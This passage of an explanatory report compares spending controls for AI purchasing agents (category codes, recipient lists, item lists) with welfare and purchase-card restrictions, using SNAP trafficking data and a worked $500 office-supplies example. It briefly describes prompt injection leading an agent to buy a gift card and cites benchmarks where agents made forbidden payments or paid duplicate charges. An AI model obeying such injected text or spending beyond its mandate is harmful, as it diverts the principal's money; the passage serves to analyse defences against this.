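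Other complaints, about delay and lost choice, apply to the principal in a different form. Having to approve every purchase causes delays that remove much of the benefit of delegating. Some Australian cardholders could not buy from the cheapest seller because it took only cash, and a principal who permits only a few sellers may also pay more.

Payment records may expose agents' principals more than they exposed cardholders. The Australian card's issuer saw where people shopped, but the public did not. Some agents pay over public blockchains, and Zhang and colleagues warn that these records can reveal whom an agent deals with and when, which may let others infer its strategy. If a company's agent suddenly buys six reports on a rival, the purchases might reveal a planned takeover. Hiding the records would protect the company but leave less evidence for settling disputes.

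A principal who writes the spending rule has consented to it, but few Australian cardholders consented to theirs. The payment provider may set rules too. Ramp's *Agent cards* lists categories where agents can't buy, including pharmacies and computer network and information services. An office might well want its agent to buy bandages or access to a database. The office can at least look for another provider, a choice most people in the Australian trial sites didn't have.

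Objections about how restrictions affect people still apply when an agent shops for a benefit recipient. The Colorado mother who needs juice boxes to correct her blood sugar still couldn't buy them with her benefits if software placed the order, although nobody would see the refusal.

### Why 1.6 percent is not a forecast

USDA estimates that stores trafficked 1.6 percent of SNAP benefits, but that figure covers only one kind of diversion, so it is not enough to budget for losses by AI agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2018) points out that there is no standard trafficking rate for recipients and no overall rate of recipient fraud.

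The 1.6 percent is also an average over a particular mix of stores. In Wilson's stricter estimate, small stores took 15.3 percent of benefits and trafficked 10.22 percent of what they took, while large stores trafficked about 0.01 percent:

0.153 × 10.22% + 0.847 × 0.01% ≈ 1.6%

If recipients did half their shopping at small stores and nothing else changed, the average would be 5.1 percent. AI agents may buy from large retailers, one-person data services and other agents, and nobody knows how much they will spend with each kind of seller or how honest each kind will be.

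The rate also reflects recipients' need for cash, the penalties that shop owners risk and USDA's monitoring. Some of these factors may change even within SNAP. According to GAO, USDA officials said in July 2025 that their proposal for larger trafficking fines would be delayed until December 2026. They also had not decided when to carry out the next trafficking study.

Benchmarks of agents can't show what share of the money an agent would lose in ordinary business. Uchibeke found forbidden payments in 0.18 percent of runs without an outside check, while agents in tests by Chen and colleagues paid 48 percent of repeat charges. The rates are so far apart because the studies used different tricks and models and counted different things. Both studies also measured only responses to attacks. A payer could estimate its share of losses only from its own agents and sellers, and would have to redo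 the estimate after changing the model.

### $500 for office supplies

Suppose an office gives an agent $500 for supplies and considers three rules. A category rule allows any seller whose MCC is for office supplies. A recipient list allows one shop. An item list allows certain products in set quantities, from any seller that sends product codes.

The agent attempts seven payments, which add up to $500. The office would want the first four. All the amounts are illustrative.

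| Attempted payment | Category rule | Recipient list | Item list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper from the listed shop, $60 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Toner from the listed shop, $120 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shipping boxes from a wholesale club, $50 | Wrongly refused | Wrongly refused | Allowed |
| New model of stapler from the listed shop, $20 | Allowed | Allowed | Wrongly refused |
| Gift card from the listed shop, $80 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
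| Second charge for the same toner, $120 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Pens from a fake site with an office-supply code, $50 | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| **Wrongful declines** | $50 | $50 | $20 |
| **Remaining diversion** | $250 | $200 | $50 |
| **Upkeep in the first month** | $10 | $30 | $120 |

The upkeep figures are based on an assumed staff cost of $60 an hour. The office spends ten minutes on an exception to the category rule, half an hour checking two possible sellers for the recipient list, or two hours classifying 60 products for the item list.

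The category rule is the cheapest and lets the most purchases through. A merchant category code (MCC) reflects a merchant's primary business, according to *Merchant Authorization Controls (MAC)*, part of the US Defense Department's guidance on purchase cards. A wholesale club therefore doesn't count as an office supplier, even if it sells a lot of paper. Some universities, including Michigan Tech, block wholesale clubs on their staff cards.

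The merchant category code can also fail to identify the seller. Envision Xpress' *GPC Frequently Asked Questions*, citing Defense Department guidance, warns that payment services such as PayPal can hide the real merchant and so let a purchase through a category block.

Universities' card rules show how people cope with wrongful declines. Boise State University's *Restricted Merchant Categories* (2019) says the university restricts more than 300 categories but handles most requests to unblock one on the same day. An employee can work on something else in the meantime, but an agent working overnight would have to leave the order until morning. At Michigan Tech, more than four attempts at a prohibited purchase disable the card for the rest of the day, and an agent that kept retrying could reach that limit in seconds.

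Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. Such an attack could get an agent to buy a gift card from a shop whose merchant category is allowed. Hoppier writes, "There is no prompt injection against a merchant category restriction," which is true only in the sense that no message can change a seller's category code.

The recipient list blocks payments to the fake site, but it doesn't limit what the agent buys from the listed shop or how often the shop charges for it.

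The item list leaves the least diversion, but its upkeep takes almost a quarter of the budget in the first month. That kind of work can be justified in WIC because one state's list serves every family in the program, while this list serves a single agent. The result also depends on the wholesale club sending product codes. Without them, the item list also blocks the boxes, and wrongful declines rise from $20 to $70. Together, the recipient and item lists would stop all the diversion in the example but wrongly block $70 of the $250 the office wanted to spend.

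For a budget this small, the office would probably do better with the recipient list and two additions. It could ask the shop to block gift cards, in effect a prohibited list with one entry. It could also have software compare each charge with earlier receipts and listed prices before paying, as Chen and colleagues recommend. This combination would stop all three unwanted payments and wrongly refuse only the boxes. The software could refer that charge to a person instead of declining it.

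The example makes these controls look more effective than they are, because every unwanted payment in it is of a kind they are designed to catch. They would allow the agent to spend the whole $500 at the listed shop on paper that the office didn't need.
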